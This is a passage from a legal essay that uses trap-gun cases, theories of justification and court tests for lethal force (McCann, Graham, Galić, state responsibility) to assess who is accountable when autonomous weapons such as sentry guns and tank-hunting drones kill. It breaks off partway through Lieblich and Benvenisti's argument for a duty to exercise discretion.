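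The best-known trap-gun case is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Intruders had been breaking into Edward and Bertha Briney's empty farmhouse for about a decade. In June 1967 the couple fixed a shotgun to an iron bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom doorknob. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to leg height at Bertha's suggestion. Five weeks later Marvin Katko, who was looking for old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door and lost much of his lower leg. He pleaded guilty to larceny and paid a $50 fine. A jury awarded him $30,000 in damages.

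The Iowa judges upheld the award because the Brineys could not lawfully have shot Katko themselves for stealing jars. Justice Larson dissented, partly because the jury had never decided whether the couple meant to hit intruders or only to scare them. The majority also quoted a passage from the Restatement under which an owner cannot gain a right to shoot harmless trespassers by announcing that he will, which undercuts *Ilott*. On that view, warning signs around an automated killing zone may reduce the number of victims, but they do not make it lawful to shoot people who enter anyway.

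### *People v. Ceballos*

Don Ceballos lived alone above his garage in San Anselmo, California. He sometimes slept in the garage, and he kept about $2,500 worth of property there. In March 1970 somebody stole tools from his home, and on 12 May he found the garage lock bent and pry marks on a door. The next day he mounted a loaded .22 pistol inside, aimed it at the middle of the doors, and wired it to fire if one of them opened several inches.

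Stephen, aged 16, and Robert, aged 15, had damaged the lock. They came back on the afternoon of 15 May, while Ceballos was out. Neither had a gun or a knife. They looked through the windows and saw nobody. Stephen removed the lock with a crowbar and pulled the door, and the pistol shot him in the face. He later testified that he had wanted musical equipment to sell so he could repay a friend, but that he might not have gone through with it.

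Ceballos told the police he had wanted to protect the little he owned. At his trial he added that he was afraid of coming home one night to find a desperate thief inside. The jury convicted him of assault with a deadly weapon, and he received probation. On appeal he argued that he could lawfully have shot a burglar himself, so he could also rig a pistol and a wire to do it. The court unanimously rejected this argument.

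It first objected to such devices in general because they endanger children, firefighters and police officers. It also said that a person who is present may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, whereas deadly mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion".

The judges then refused to bring the "were he present" exception into criminal law. If two neighbours set identical guns on the same night, a murderer might open one door and a lost child the other. Under the exception, the first neighbour would have committed no crime and the second a very serious one, although they did the same thing and knew the same facts. The court took this objection, that liability would depend on "fortuitous results", from the commentary on the Model Penal Code, a model statute for American states. The exception also cannot tell people beforehand what they may do, as a criminal law should.

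Ceballos would have lost even with the exception. At common law, people could kill to prevent a felony only if it was "forcible and atrocious", such as murder, rape or robbery. Burglary used to count, but California had widened its definition to include walking into a shop intending to steal. The court therefore asked whether this burglary threatened death or serious injury. It did not, because the two boys were the only people there.

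The judges used the same point to distinguish an earlier case, in which a café owner hid on his premises after dark and lawfully shot a burglar without warning. One difference was that the owner was inside. The result is a little odd, because a device that keeps an owner out of danger also removes the justification that danger might have given him if he had stayed. Brehm's argument about replacing border guards with machines has the same structure.

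Ceballos also argued that the law would have allowed him to shoot Stephen to arrest a felon. The court answered that the statute applied only to people trying to make an arrest, and Ceballos had been trying to protect his property and himself, so on this point, at least, his purpose mattered as well as the facts.

### What a better device would change

If a garage gun had cameras and software that could reliably distinguish killers from children, and it gave a warning and fired only at someone about to kill, the danger to firefighters would largely disappear. So would most of the objection about luck, because the owner would know when he switched the gun on that practically everyone it shot would be a lawful target. That objection still applies in full to the sentry gun with its single condition, because its owners don't know who will cross.

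Legislatures can avoid the problem of luck by punishing people for setting the device. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it a crime to set any trap that is meant for a person and can cause serious injury, whether or not anyone walks into it. Turley (2019), writing about an Illinois murder conviction over a spring gun in a shed, says most states ban these devices.

The ruling on burglary would apply however well the trap gun could distinguish between situations, since the law doesn't allow killing someone to protect a guitar. But the ruling doesn't depend on deliberation, because the shooting would have been just as unjustified if Ceballos had watched the boys from across the street, thought hard about it and shot Stephen himself.

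That leaves "mercy or discretion", which are different things. Discretion means noticing that deadly force is unnecessary, perhaps because the burglar is a boy who would run at a shout. *Spring Guns*, a section of a criminal law textbook, likewise objects that a trap gun cannot tell whether a warning or lesser force would be enough. Good software might be able to tell. Mercy means sparing someone the law would allow you to kill, and greater accuracy would not make software merciful.

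The argument from mercy probably doesn't prove much on its own, whatever mercy's place in war. The judges never suggested that a householder facing a murderer must consider sparing him, and they said only that someone who is present might change his mind. Defenders of trap guns, whose case the textbook also sets out, argue that if the law lets an occupant kill, it should not matter whether he does it personally or through an "agent". They add that the device may be especially valuable to someone old or infirm. Their argument is poor when the device is a wire and a pistol, which shoots anyone who trips it, but becomes much stronger as the device improves.

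### Constable Dadson's ignorance

The police magazine Top Cover recounts that in 1850 George Dadson, a parish constable in Kent, was guarding a copse from which people had been stealing wood. A man called Waters came out with some wood and ran when Dadson told him to stop. Dadson shot him in the leg. The law then allowed a constable to shoot a fleeing felon if there was no other way to catch him. Stealing wood was not ordinarily a felony, but it became one if the thief had enough previous convictions. Waters had enough, but Dadson did not know that when he fired.

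The judges upheld Dadson's conviction because the felony was "not known to the prisoner at the time". Westen (2018), in *Unwitting Justification*, doubts that criminal lawyers can document another real case of someone who acted without knowing the facts that would have justified him. A sentry gun would create such a case every time it happened to hit a real attacker.

*Dadson* and section 85 point in opposite directions, although one concerns crime and the other compensation:

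| | The facts really justified force | They only seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Shooter who reasonably believes force is justified | Not liable | Usually not liable |
| Shooter who knows of no justification, as in *Dadson* | Guilty | Guilty |
| Owner of a trap gun under section 85 | Not liable | Liable |

The outcome in the first two rows depends on what the shooter believed, but in the last it depends only on the facts. It is hard to see why a man who shoots without knowing he is justified should be guilty when a man whose trap gun fires without his knowledge is not liable. *Ceballos* removes the inconsistency by refusing the exception in criminal cases, but the court relied on luck and public danger and did not discuss *Dadson*.

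### The deed or the reason

The modern argument about such cases began in 1975, between the American criminal lawyers Paul Robinson and George Fletcher. Robinson holds that the deed justifies. His argument, from Robinson (1975), in *A Theory of Justification*, runs roughly as follows:

1. The criminal law exists to deal with harm to society. Without harm, there is nothing to avenge.
2. An act that prevents a greater harm than it causes does society no harm on balance.
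3. Whether an act prevented a greater harm depends on the facts, whatever the actor believed.
4. So a person who unknowingly prevents the greater harm has not committed the completed crime.

Robinson (1996), in *Competing Theories of Justification*, adds that this approach communicates the rules of conduct to the public more clearly. If the law calls people justified both when they did the right thing and when they made an understandable mistake, nobody can tell from an acquittal what they are allowed to do next time.

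Fletcher holds that the actor's reasons justify. He replied to Robinson in the same year, and the encyclopedia entry by Fletcher, in *Justification*, gives a compact version of the argument:

1. Killing a person breaks a general prohibition even when the killing is lawful.
2. A justification is a good reason for breaking the prohibition.
3. People can act on a reason only if they know the facts that supply it.
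4. So a person who does not know the facts has no justification.

Fletcher's example is a patient who hits his doctor, perhaps because he is angry about the fee, without knowing that she is about to kill him by injecting air into his veins. The patient has committed an assault. Fletcher contrasts this with a man who shoots at someone already dead. The shooter's ignorance doesn't matter, because homicide requires a living victim. For Fletcher, a justification needs both the right facts and the right reason. Someone who reasonably but wrongly believes that he is under attack is only excused.

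The second premise is the decisive one. Gardner, in *Justifications and Reasons*, distinguishes whether there *were* sufficient reasons for an action from whether the person acted *for* sufficient reasons. Robinson can agree that a justification is a good reason but insist that the reason need only exist. Fletcher's third premise then doesn't refute him, because it concerns only reasons that people act on. Fletcher can reject Robinson's first premise. If the criminal law also judges how people treat one another, the patient has wronged his doctor even though the blow did more good than harm.

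In *Testing Competing Theories of Justification*, Robinson and Darley (1998) ran experiments on lay intuitions and concluded that these intuitions fit the deeds theory and not the reasons theory. That supports Robinson's position if the criminal law ought to track popular judgement, but it does not show that the judgement is right.

Westen argues that less is at stake than the two camps suppose. In his main example, taken from the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff, Jill shoots Earl dead in a restaurant because she dislikes his nose. Unknown to her, Earl was about to murder a business rival, and shooting him was the only way to prevent it. Even if the facts justified the killing, Jill did everything she thought necessary to murder an innocent man, so she is guilty of at least *attempted* murder. The two camps disagree about whether she is also guilty of murder.

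Westen sides with Robinson, drawing on Plato's *Laws*. A would-be murderer who misses deserves as much punishment as one who succeeds, but society punishes him less because it is relieved that nobody died. Society is also relieved that Jill killed Earl, since the alternative was the death of an innocent person. This is a plausible account of how severely to punish Jill, but it is less useful to somebody deciding whether to fire. Steinhoff complains that an objective test gives people no guidance, and Jill could not have used a fact she didn't know. The abstract of *Unwitting Justification* quotes Anthony Duff, another criminal law theorist, calling the whole debate "irresoluble".

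### Who had a reason to shoot the raider?

Robinson's theory seems to favour the sentry gun. If the man was about to murder the guards, shooting him prevented a greater harm, and it does not matter that the gun responded only to the crossing. The soldiers who installed it might not even be guilty of an attempt. Westen notes that most American jurisdictions limit attempts to people who act with purpose or knowledge. These soldiers hoped to hit raiders but knew that a farmer might come along, which is recklessness, and many of the same jurisdictions punish that under separate endangerment laws.

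But this result assumes that the deed is the single shot. *Testing Competing Theories* (2013) describes justified conduct as conduct that society would happily tolerate in similar circumstances in future. Society might well tolerate shooting a murderous raider, but it would be much less happy to tolerate what the soldiers actually did, which was to leave a gun on a footpath for months to shoot whoever crossed. If installing the gun is the deed, its justification depends on everyone the gun was likely to hit, and happening to hit a raider isn't enough to justify it. The deeds theory then requires no deliberation before each shot, but it doesn't excuse a careless choice of target profile.

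Under Fletcher's theory, the shooting seems unjustified because nobody knew about the raider. But unlike Jill, who had no good reason to act, the soldiers installed the gun to stop murderous raiders, and it stopped one. It is unclear whether a general reason, formed in advance, can justify shooting a man they knew nothing about.

A simple test is whether the gun would still have fired if the justifying fact had been absent. Dadson would have shot Waters without the earlier convictions, so they played no part in what he did. The sentry gun would also have shot a farmer, so the raid played no part either. The drone's commander, by contrast, has good grounds to expect enemy tanks and sends a weapon that searches for them. If the drone can reliably tell a tank from a bulldozer, the fact that makes the strike lawful also triggers it. One can then fairly say that the commander acted for the right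 reason, even without having thought about this particular tank.

Fletcher might object that knowing what sort of thing will turn up is different from knowing that it has. His requirement that the actor "know and act on" the circumstances can be read that strictly, and it would then rule out the drone as well. Even on that reading, the actor must know the facts but need not deliberate. A guard who sees the raider's grenade and fires at once has the right reason, even if he does not stop to weigh it.

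Supporters of the reasons theory disagree about which reasons count. Edwards (2023), in *Justification and Motivation*, discusses a dispute between Gardner and Andrew Simester on this question, so it would be rash to treat the theory as a settled test for weapons.

### From farmhouses to armed robots

A few writers have applied trap-gun law to robots. *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) uses *Katko* to ask whether owners may let security robots injure or kill thieves. A journalist at The Next Web compares spring guns with a heat-tracking autonomous sentry gun that a Syrian man built in 2018.

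The fullest treatment is *Gunba Control* by Szymanski (2021), a US Army lawyer. The Gunba is an imaginary armed robot that resembles a robotic vacuum cleaner. In his example, a 76-year-old man locks himself in his bedroom, watches live video from the robot on his phone, sees an intruder with a knife, and presses a button to make the robot shoot. Szymanski considers target identification a major difference from the Brineys' shotgun, because the Gunba's owner can see whether the intruder is a mere trespasser. He concludes that the US Constitution would probably protect the Gunba, but not an armed flying drone or a robot dog that guards the outside of the house.

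The Gunba has a human in the loop, and Szymanski deliberately leaves fully autonomous weapons aside. Under the comment on section 85, a reasonable belief in danger protects a person who shoots, but the owner of a trap gun is protected only if the danger is real. Szymanski therefore goes too far in suggesting that the Brineys' gun might have been lawful if they had been in the building and reasonably believed that Katko endangered them.

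Trap-gun law also governs private owners, who can usually call the police. States give their own forces wider but limited powers. Since 1985, American police may shoot a fleeing suspect only if they have good grounds to think him seriously dangerous. Under that rule, Waters's convictions for stealing wood would not justify a constable in shooting him, even if the constable knew about them.

Sinclair (2018) proposes in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms* that the more autonomous a police robot is, the less lethal its weapons should be. Fully autonomous robots would carry no weapons designed only to kill, while a remotely controlled robot working with a human partner could use deadly force. In 2016, Dallas police used such a robot, carrying a pound of explosive, to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. Unlike the owner of a trap gun,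 the police knew whom they were killing and why.

Moving from property defence to war changes the answer more than replacing a tripwire with a camera. A householder may kill only to stop a grave threat, so most trap guns fail the "were he present" test. Where status-based targeting is lawful, the sentry gun would pass the same test whenever it hit a raider who was still fighting, even one who was only scouting, and the drone would pass for every enemy tank. This illustrates Crootof's warning that lawyers cannot simply apply rules made for other things to autonomous weapons, since a test that is strict for householders becomes permissive in war.

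Under humanitarian law, by contrast, a lucky outcome does not excuse a failure to take precautions. A commander who skipped a feasible check for civilian vehicles before launching the drone would have broken the rule of precautions even if everything the drone hit turned out to be a tank.

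## How courts and tribunals review a decision to use lethal force

When a soldier or police officer kills someone, prosecutors may consider charges, a coroner may hold an inquest, relatives may sue, and an international court may decide whether the state broke its obligations. These proceedings give very different weight to what the person who fired was thinking. A criminal court may have to acquit a sincere but foolish officer, whereas a state can be responsible for a death that nobody intended. This difference matters for autonomous weapons because nobody is thinking about the tank in the 22nd minute of the drone's flight, so a court would have no one's thoughts to examine.

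### What the shooter honestly believed

On 6 March 1988, soldiers of the SAS, a British special forces unit, shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar. Their superiors had told them that the three had left a car bomb, that any of them could set it off by pressing a button, and that they would probably do so if challenged. Daniel McCann and Mairead Farrell appeared to make threatening hand movements when the soldiers confronted them. Sean Savage moved his arm towards his jacket pocket, and the soldiers shot him sixteen times. None of the three had a weapon or a detonator, and there was no bomb in the car.

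In *McCann and Others v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights held that the soldiers' own actions did not violate the right to life. State agents may justify lethal force by an honest belief held "for good reasons" at the time, even if it later proves mistaken. The judges thought a stricter rule would put an unrealistic burden on soldiers and police, and might lead to their deaths or those of others.

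"Good reasons" could mean reasons that would satisfy a detached observer, or reasons that seemed good to the shooter. The Court had to choose between these readings after London police killed Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, on 22 July 2005. The day before, several men had tried and failed to set off bombs on the city's transport network. De Menezes lived in a block of flats that police had linked to one of the suspects and were watching. They followed him to Stockwell underground station, where two firearms officers who took him for the suspect shot him dead in a train carriage.

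Prosecutors charged neither officer. Under English law, people may use force to defend themselves or others if they honestly believe it is necessary, even if that belief is mistaken and unreasonable. The force must be reasonable on the facts as they believed them to be. Whether the belief was reasonable matters only as evidence of whether they really held it. At the inquest, the coroner refused to let the jury consider a verdict of unlawful killing against the officers, because the jury could not properly have found that their belief was dishonest.

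De Menezes's cousin complained to the European Court of Human Rights that this rule had kept the authorities from asking whether the officers' belief was reasonable. She lost in *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom* (2016). The majority reasoned that judges should try to put themselves in the position of the person who fired. They treated reasonableness as a factor in deciding whether a belief was honest, not as a separate requirement. They also noted that the Court had never accepted a self-defence claim as honest and then found a violation because the reasons for it were not good enough.

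This test is very subjective, and it can protect an officer whose judgement is poor as long as he is sincere. It also presupposes a person who can be sincere, so it cannot be applied to a target profile, which can only be accurate or inaccurate. Lawyers can question an officer about what he saw and why he fired, and a jury can disbelieve him.

A similar rule in humanitarian law comes from the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general. In late 1944 his army was retreating through northern Norway. He expected Soviet troops to pursue it, so he had his men remove the inhabitants and destroy their houses and anything else the enemy might use. The pursuit never came. In 1948, in the *Hostages* case, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge but convicted him of other crimes. In the central passage, quoted in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*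 (Pacholska, 2022), the tribunal found that conditions "as they appeared to the defendant at the time" allowed him to conclude honestly that military necessity required the destruction. It said he might have misjudged the situation but had committed no crime.

The Rendulic rule arose from a case about property, but states have since taken the same approach to attacks. Under New Zealand's military manual, a commander who honestly believes that a place is a legitimate military target does not act unlawfully if it later proves to be civilian. The American manual requires commanders to decide in good faith on the information they have.

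Rendulic ordered soldiers to burn the houses, and the tribunal examined his judgement when he gave the order. This makes his case a useful precedent for reviewing a commander who launches a drone. The comparison is limited, though, because the soldiers who carried out his order could see what they were burning.

The most serious criminal charges also require proof of intent. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, it is a war crime to *intentionally* direct an attack against civilians. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind. A commander who sincerely mistakes a tractor for a tank has not committed this crime, even if any competent officer would have recognised the tractor.

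### Errors made before the shooting

The United Kingdom still lost the *McCann* case, by ten votes to nine, because the majority faulted the operation that had led the soldiers to their mistaken belief. The authorities had let the three suspects enter Gibraltar when they could have tried to arrest them at the border. They also had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong, for instance that the three had come only to scout the area.

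The suspicion of a bomb became a certainty as people passed it on. A soldier looked briefly at the parked car from outside and reported a suspected bomb, partly because the aerial looked older than the car. He was not an expert in explosives or radio, and the judges took his report to mean only that he could not rule a bomb out. The soldiers who fired understood that there definitely was one. They had also been trained to keep shooting until a suspect was dead. In the majority's view, presenting guesses as certainties to soldiers with this training made the use of lethal force "almost unavoidable".

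The nine dissenting judges accused the majority of hindsight. They argued that only the suspects knew what they intended, that the authorities might not have had enough evidence to hold them at the border, and that releasing them would have alerted the IRA that its plan was no longer secret. This is a fair criticism of the arrest point, but it is less convincing about the briefing, because the authorities could have passed on the word "suspected" without hindsight.

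The planning part of *McCann* is probably more important for autonomous weapons than the part about honest belief. The Court found a violation even though it accepted that the soldiers who fired had done nothing wrong. A similar review of the drone could cover the people who wrote the target profile, tested it and chose the search area. Designers may know that most objects of a given shape and temperature are tanks, but the drone treats every match as a tank. A probability is then treated as a certainty, much as it was in Gibraltar.

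The de Menezes case also shows that a domestic court can condemn an operation without finding an individual culprit. Prosecutors charged the office of the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, as the officers' employer, under a health and safety statute. They listed nineteen failings, including that firearms officers had reached the flats too late, that briefings had been inaccurate, and that doubts about whether de Menezes was the suspect had not reached the control room. In 2007 a jury convicted the office, and the judge fined it £175,000. The jury added that Cressida Dick, the senior officer in charge that morning, bore no "personal culpability".

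A charge of gross negligence manslaughter would have required proof against a particular officer. The coroner noted that the law does not allow the failings of several people to be combined to prove the offence. When a drone hits a tractor, the causes may likewise include a small set of test images, an old map and a hurried commander, none of them serious enough to convict anyone. An organisational offence can cover all three, but the punishment falls on a public body, which pays its fine with public money.

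### What a reasonable officer or commander would have done

American courts apply a more objective test to the police. The leading case, in which nobody died, began in November 1984, when Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He went in, saw a queue and hurried out. A police officer in Charlotte, North Carolina, thought this suspicious and stopped the car. Other officers arrived, handcuffed Graham, ignored his friend's request for sugar and threw him headfirst into a police car. Graham suffered a broken foot and other injuries, and the police learned that nothing had happened in the shop.

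In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a test that considered whether officers had acted "maliciously and sadistically". The lower courts had rejected Graham's claim partly because the officers had not. Judges must instead ask whether the force was objectively reasonable from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight and with allowance for split-second decisions. The officer's motives do not affect whether the force was lawful, though evidence of ill will may help a jury decide whether to believe the officer's account.

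Convicted prisoners face a different test because they have to rely on the Constitution's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments". The U.S. Supreme Court reads "cruel" as requiring some inquiry into the guard's state of mind. In a case that *Graham* discusses, a guard shot a prisoner in the knee during a riot, and the outcome depended on whether officials had used force in good faith to restore order or to cause harm. If an automated gun had fired the shot, there might have been no malice at the scene to prove, so the prisoner could lose a claim that would have succeeded against a malicious guard.

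*Graham* avoids that difficulty because a court can ask what a reasonable officer would have done even if no officer was there. But the test does not transfer to machines unchanged. Joh (2016), in *Policing Police Robots*, observes that courts give the police wide latitude because human judgement is fallible in frightening situations. Robots feel no fear or anger, so Joh asks whether the range of reasonable force should be narrower for them. There is a good case that it should be. If courts tolerate an officer's mistakes because of danger and panic, that reason does not apply to a machine, which faces neither.

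Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, in *Regulating Police Robots*, reach a similar conclusion by separating the rules that restrict the police from those that give them powers. A rule against arbitrary detention should bind a robot too, since the harm to the person detained is the same. A power that exists to keep officers safe should not pass to a robot automatically. Brehm makes the same point about replacing border guards with machines.

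*Graham* left some room for argument about how far back a court should look. One federal appeals court considered only the moment when the officer perceived the threat. According to SCOTUSblog's *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule in a case about a fatal traffic stop, and Justice Kagan's opinion held that the inquiry into reasonableness "has no time limit". The longer view is useful for autonomous weapons because the important human decisions all come before the shot, so a court that could consider only the moment of firing would find no human decision to assess.

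In war, the equivalent figure is the reasonable commander. In 2003 a trial chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who led the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo for much of the 1990s siege, over a campaign of shelling and sniping against civilians. The judges assessed whether an attack was disproportionate by asking whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. They applied a similar test to identification, under which an attacker may not target someone if it would be unreasonable, given what he knows, to believe that the person is a combatant.

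One incident in the case was the shelling of a football match that about 200 people were watching. Some were soldiers, but the judges held that an attack on such a crowd, with many children in it, would clearly have been excessive. They did not need to know whether or how the gunners had weighed the soldiers against the children.

This test measures the decision against an imaginary reasonable commander, so it does not strictly require the real commander to deliberate. Someone who launches the drone on a whim could pass if the information he had would have satisfied a careful officer, though he might still have broken the separate rule of precautions. To convict Galić, the trial chamber also had to find a guilty state of mind. It held that an attacker acts "wilfully" if he is reckless but not if he is merely negligent. On that reading, a commander who knew that his drone often confused tractors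 with tanks and launched it over farmland anyway might be guilty. He would probably be harder to convict under the Rome Statute, which requires intention.

### When the state is responsible

A state can break its obligations without anyone having committed a crime. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A commander is an organ of the state, so his official acts count as the state's own, even if he disobeys orders. Intention or fault matters only if the particular obligation requires it.

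Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaches the rule of distinction when its forces attack civilians by mistake. On one view, the treaty text forbids attacks on civilians without mentioning intention, while the related criminal provisions do mention it, so the drafters must have meant the basic rule to apply regardless of intention. The state would then be in breach however understandable the mistake. On the other view, *directing* an attack at civilians implies some intention, which an honest and reasonable mistake would rule out.

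Pacholska considers the second view defensible and finds modest support for it. In 2005 a commission on claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia accepted that Eritrean shelling had damaged civilian property, but it rejected liability because the evidence did not suggest an intention to target civilians "or other unlawful conduct". An English court said in 2017 that the principle prohibits intentional attacks on civilians, and Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken similar positions.

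This evidence is rather thin. The claims commission also named indiscriminate attacks as a possible ground of liability, and an attack can be indiscriminate even if the attacker doesn't wish to hit civilians. The English court was mainly considering what counts as a *serious* violation. Some scholars add that states often compensate victims of honest mistakes without admitting liability. Pacholska rightly discounts this argument, because states also pay for obvious violations without admitting liability. The United States did so after its aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. The attackers had mistaken the hospital for another building, but they had failed to take feasible precautions. The American investigation treated the attack as a breach of the rules on both precautions and distinction.

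To test the issue, Pacholska imagines a military base with an automated defence system that looks for people near the base who carry weapons and behave in a hostile way, for example by ignoring warnings. One night, villagers fleeing an armed group approach through the fields, carrying machetes to protect themselves. They do not heed the lights and audio warnings. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, the sentries wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and he authorises fire. In another version, the system fires without human authorisation.

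Pacholska concludes that the state is not responsible in the version with the sentries if nobody could feasibly have done more to check. The mistake was honest and reasonable, and it makes no difference whether the bad information came from software or a sentry. When the system fires alone, the state has breached the rules on both precautions and distinction, because it omitted a feasible check. The wrongful act is the commander's decision to use such a system.

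The villagers die in both versions because the sentries make the same mistake as the machine, but the sentries' involvement changes the verdict. This is one of the clearest examples of a human assessment that matters legally even though it saves no one. But the reasoning depends on the sentries having been available. If a drone is out of radio contact and nobody could look at its target, anyone challenging the strike cannot show that the state skipped a feasible check at the moment of release. They must show instead that the commander should have used a different weapon, a smaller area or a shorter flight.

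Pacholska suggests treating future weapons that can change their own rules of operation much like organs of the state, partly to avoid blaming commanders for failures they could not understand. The weapon's conduct would then count as the state's, but if honest mistakes are exempt, it would still be unclear whether that conduct was a breach, since a machine can neither intend to attack civilians nor be honestly mistaken about them. A court would have to decide whether the state is cleared because there was no intention, or responsible because there was no honest mistake to excuse the attack.

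### When nobody formed a belief about the target

If the drone destroys a tractor that nobody has looked at, a court could review what the commander believed at launch, review the weapon's design and error rate, or find a breach simply because nobody had formed a belief about the tractor.

Reviewing the commander's belief at launch requires the smallest change to existing law. It fits the ICRC's position that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, and it resembles how the Nuremberg tribunal judged Rendulic. The court would ask what the commander knew about the area, why he expected tanks, what else might match the target profile, and whether thirty minutes was too long.

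The best objection builds on Moyes's point that the user of a sensor weapon applies force to a kind of target. The commander's belief that there are enemy tanks in the valley and the drone will find them may be honest, reasonable and even true, but it is not about the tractor. If that belief is enough, almost any launch can be excused. A court would also be giving the commander the latitude that *McCann* gave to soldiers with seconds to act, although he may have had an hour. Tight limits on area and time answer much of this objection for the drone, but little of it for a sentry gun that has been running for months.

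Investigators could review the drone's design and error rate without having to establish a state of mind. They could examine test results, rerun the drone's decision on the recorded sensor data and compare its mistakes with those of human crews. *McCann* and the health and safety conviction are precedents for judging an operation as a system.

However, an error rate describes many strikes, while a court usually has to judge one. A farmer's widow who learns that the drone is right 99 times in 100 has learned nothing about whether anyone was entitled to fire at her husband. The rate is also not a fixed property of the weapon. Suppose the drone strikes 95 per cent of the tanks it encounters and 1 per cent of the tractors:

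| Search area | Tanks | Tractors | Expected strikes on tanks | Expected strikes on tractors | Share of strikes that hit tractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured column in open country | 20 | 10 | 19 | 0.1 | about 0.5% |
| Farmland at harvest | 1 | 200 | 0.95 | 2 | about 68% |

The same drone is very accurate in open country but wrong about two times in three at harvest. A test certificate therefore cannot justify a strike unless someone also considered where the drone was going, so the court returns to what the commander believed at launch. The court may also face a practical obstacle, as Joh warns that even people with access to the source code may be unable to tell why an artificially intelligent machine made a particular decision.

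The most demanding option is to treat the lack of an honest belief about the target as a breach in itself, which has some support in human rights law. *McCann* permits force that rests on an honest belief, and nobody held one about this target. Brehm argues that people must stay involved enough to explain the reasoning behind an algorithm's decision in the concrete circumstances. Their explanation matters because states must investigate killings by their agents in a way that can establish whether the force was justified. If no one can give reasons, the investigators may have only a log of sensor readings.

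The rule in *McCann*, however, concerns mistaken beliefs. It allows a state to defend a killing that the facts did not justify. It does not follow that a killing the facts did justify is unlawful because nobody held the necessary belief. If every missing belief were a breach, a perfectly identified enemy tank would become a lawful target only once somebody glanced at a screen.

The wording better supports a narrower conclusion, that the state loses only the defence of honest mistake when no person held a belief about the target. It could still justify the strike on the tank by the facts, but it could not excuse the strike on the tractor as a mistake, because no person made one. Like the trap-gun owner under section 85 of the American Restatement, the state would bear the risk of the device's mistakes. This rule is attractive for policing, but in war it would be harsher than present law, at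 least if Pacholska is right that reasonable mistakes do not breach the rule of distinction.

### The tank, the tractor and the operator

This comparison of the tests assumes that the commander reasonably expects the drone to strike only enemy tanks. In two of the four scenarios, an operator also looks at the target in the 22nd minute and honestly and reasonably concludes that it is an enemy tank. The operator is right in one scenario, but in the other the target is a civilian tractor. Courts developed the tests in *McCann*, *Armani Da Silva* and *Graham* for policing, so the rows for those cases show what would follow if a court applied the same reasoning to the drone.

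| Test | Tank, operator assessed it | Tank, nobody assessed it | Tractor, operator took it for a tank | Tractor, nobody assessed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War crime of attacking civilians | No crime | No crime | No crime | No crime |
| Honest belief about this target (*McCann*, *Armani Da Silva*) | Justified | No belief to examine | Justified | No defence of honest mistake |
| Situation as it appeared to the commander (Rendulic) | No crime | No crime | No crime | No crime |
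| Planning and design (*McCann*) | No violation | No violation | Violation if planners allowed too little for error | Violation if planners allowed too little for error |
| Reasonable officer or commander (*Graham*, *Galić*) | Lawful | Lawful if the launch was reasonable | Lawful | Lawful if the launch was reasonable |
| State's duty of distinction, if reasonable mistakes are exempt | No breach | No breach | No breach | Breach if someone could feasibly have checked |
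| State's duty of distinction, if mistakes count | No breach | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| Missing belief treated as a breach | Lawful | Breach | Lawful | Breach |

In the tank example, deliberation affects the outcome only if a court treats the missing belief as a breach, or reads the honest-belief test so strictly that a shooter who did not know the justifying facts is guilty, as Constable Dadson was. Under most of the other tests, the operator's deliberation makes no difference when the target is a real tank. The separate duties to take precautions and to take constant care to spare civilians would still apply.

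The operator matters more when the target turns out to be a tractor. Under the honest-belief test, and under Pacholska's reading of distinction, an operator's careful but mistaken assessment can excuse a strike that would otherwise be a breach by the state. The assessment then protects the operator and the state, but not the farmer. Where mistakes count as breaches, the state is responsible whether or not an operator assessed the target.

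If the operator in the example instead recognises the tractor and fires anyway, the strike fails every test in the table and the operator has probably committed a war crime. If nobody looks at the target, nobody can know that it is a tractor. Criminal law thus gives commanders some incentive to avoid finding out what their weapons are about to hit, although the incentive is weaker because the *Galić* judges also counted recklessness. If the operator recognises the tractor and holds fire, the farmer survives and no court hears of the decision.

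## The duty to exercise discretion during an attack

When the drone destroys a real enemy tank, the strike would pass most of the tests that courts apply, whether or not anyone had looked at the tank. In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, the Israeli law professors Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) propose a duty that those tests leave out. They argue that states must keep exercising discretion throughout an attack, and that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot do so. Lieblich (2016) presented a shorter version, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, to government experts in Geneva.

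Lieblich presents it as a way out of a stalemate. One camp judges autonomous weapons by their results, and its members can answer any objection with an optimistic guess about future technology. The other camp thinks it wrong for a machine to kill whatever the results. Its members have to accept that more deaths can be better than fewer merely because a machine is involved, and they appeal to justice and due process without explaining why these apply in war. Administrative law, the law on how officials use their powers, is supposed to supply that explanation. The argument runs as follows:

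1. In modern war, a state exercises executive power over individuals. War is no longer just a contest between equal states.
2. Officials who exercise such power must use proper discretion. They must consider each decision in light of the purpose of the power and the interests of the people it affects.
3. In an attack, this duty lasts until the moment before someone pulls the trigger.
4. An autonomous weapon follows algorithms that people wrote beforehand, and it cannot reflect on its own reasoning as people do. It therefore acts on *bound discretion*: people fixed the outcome in advance, and new circumstances cannot change it.
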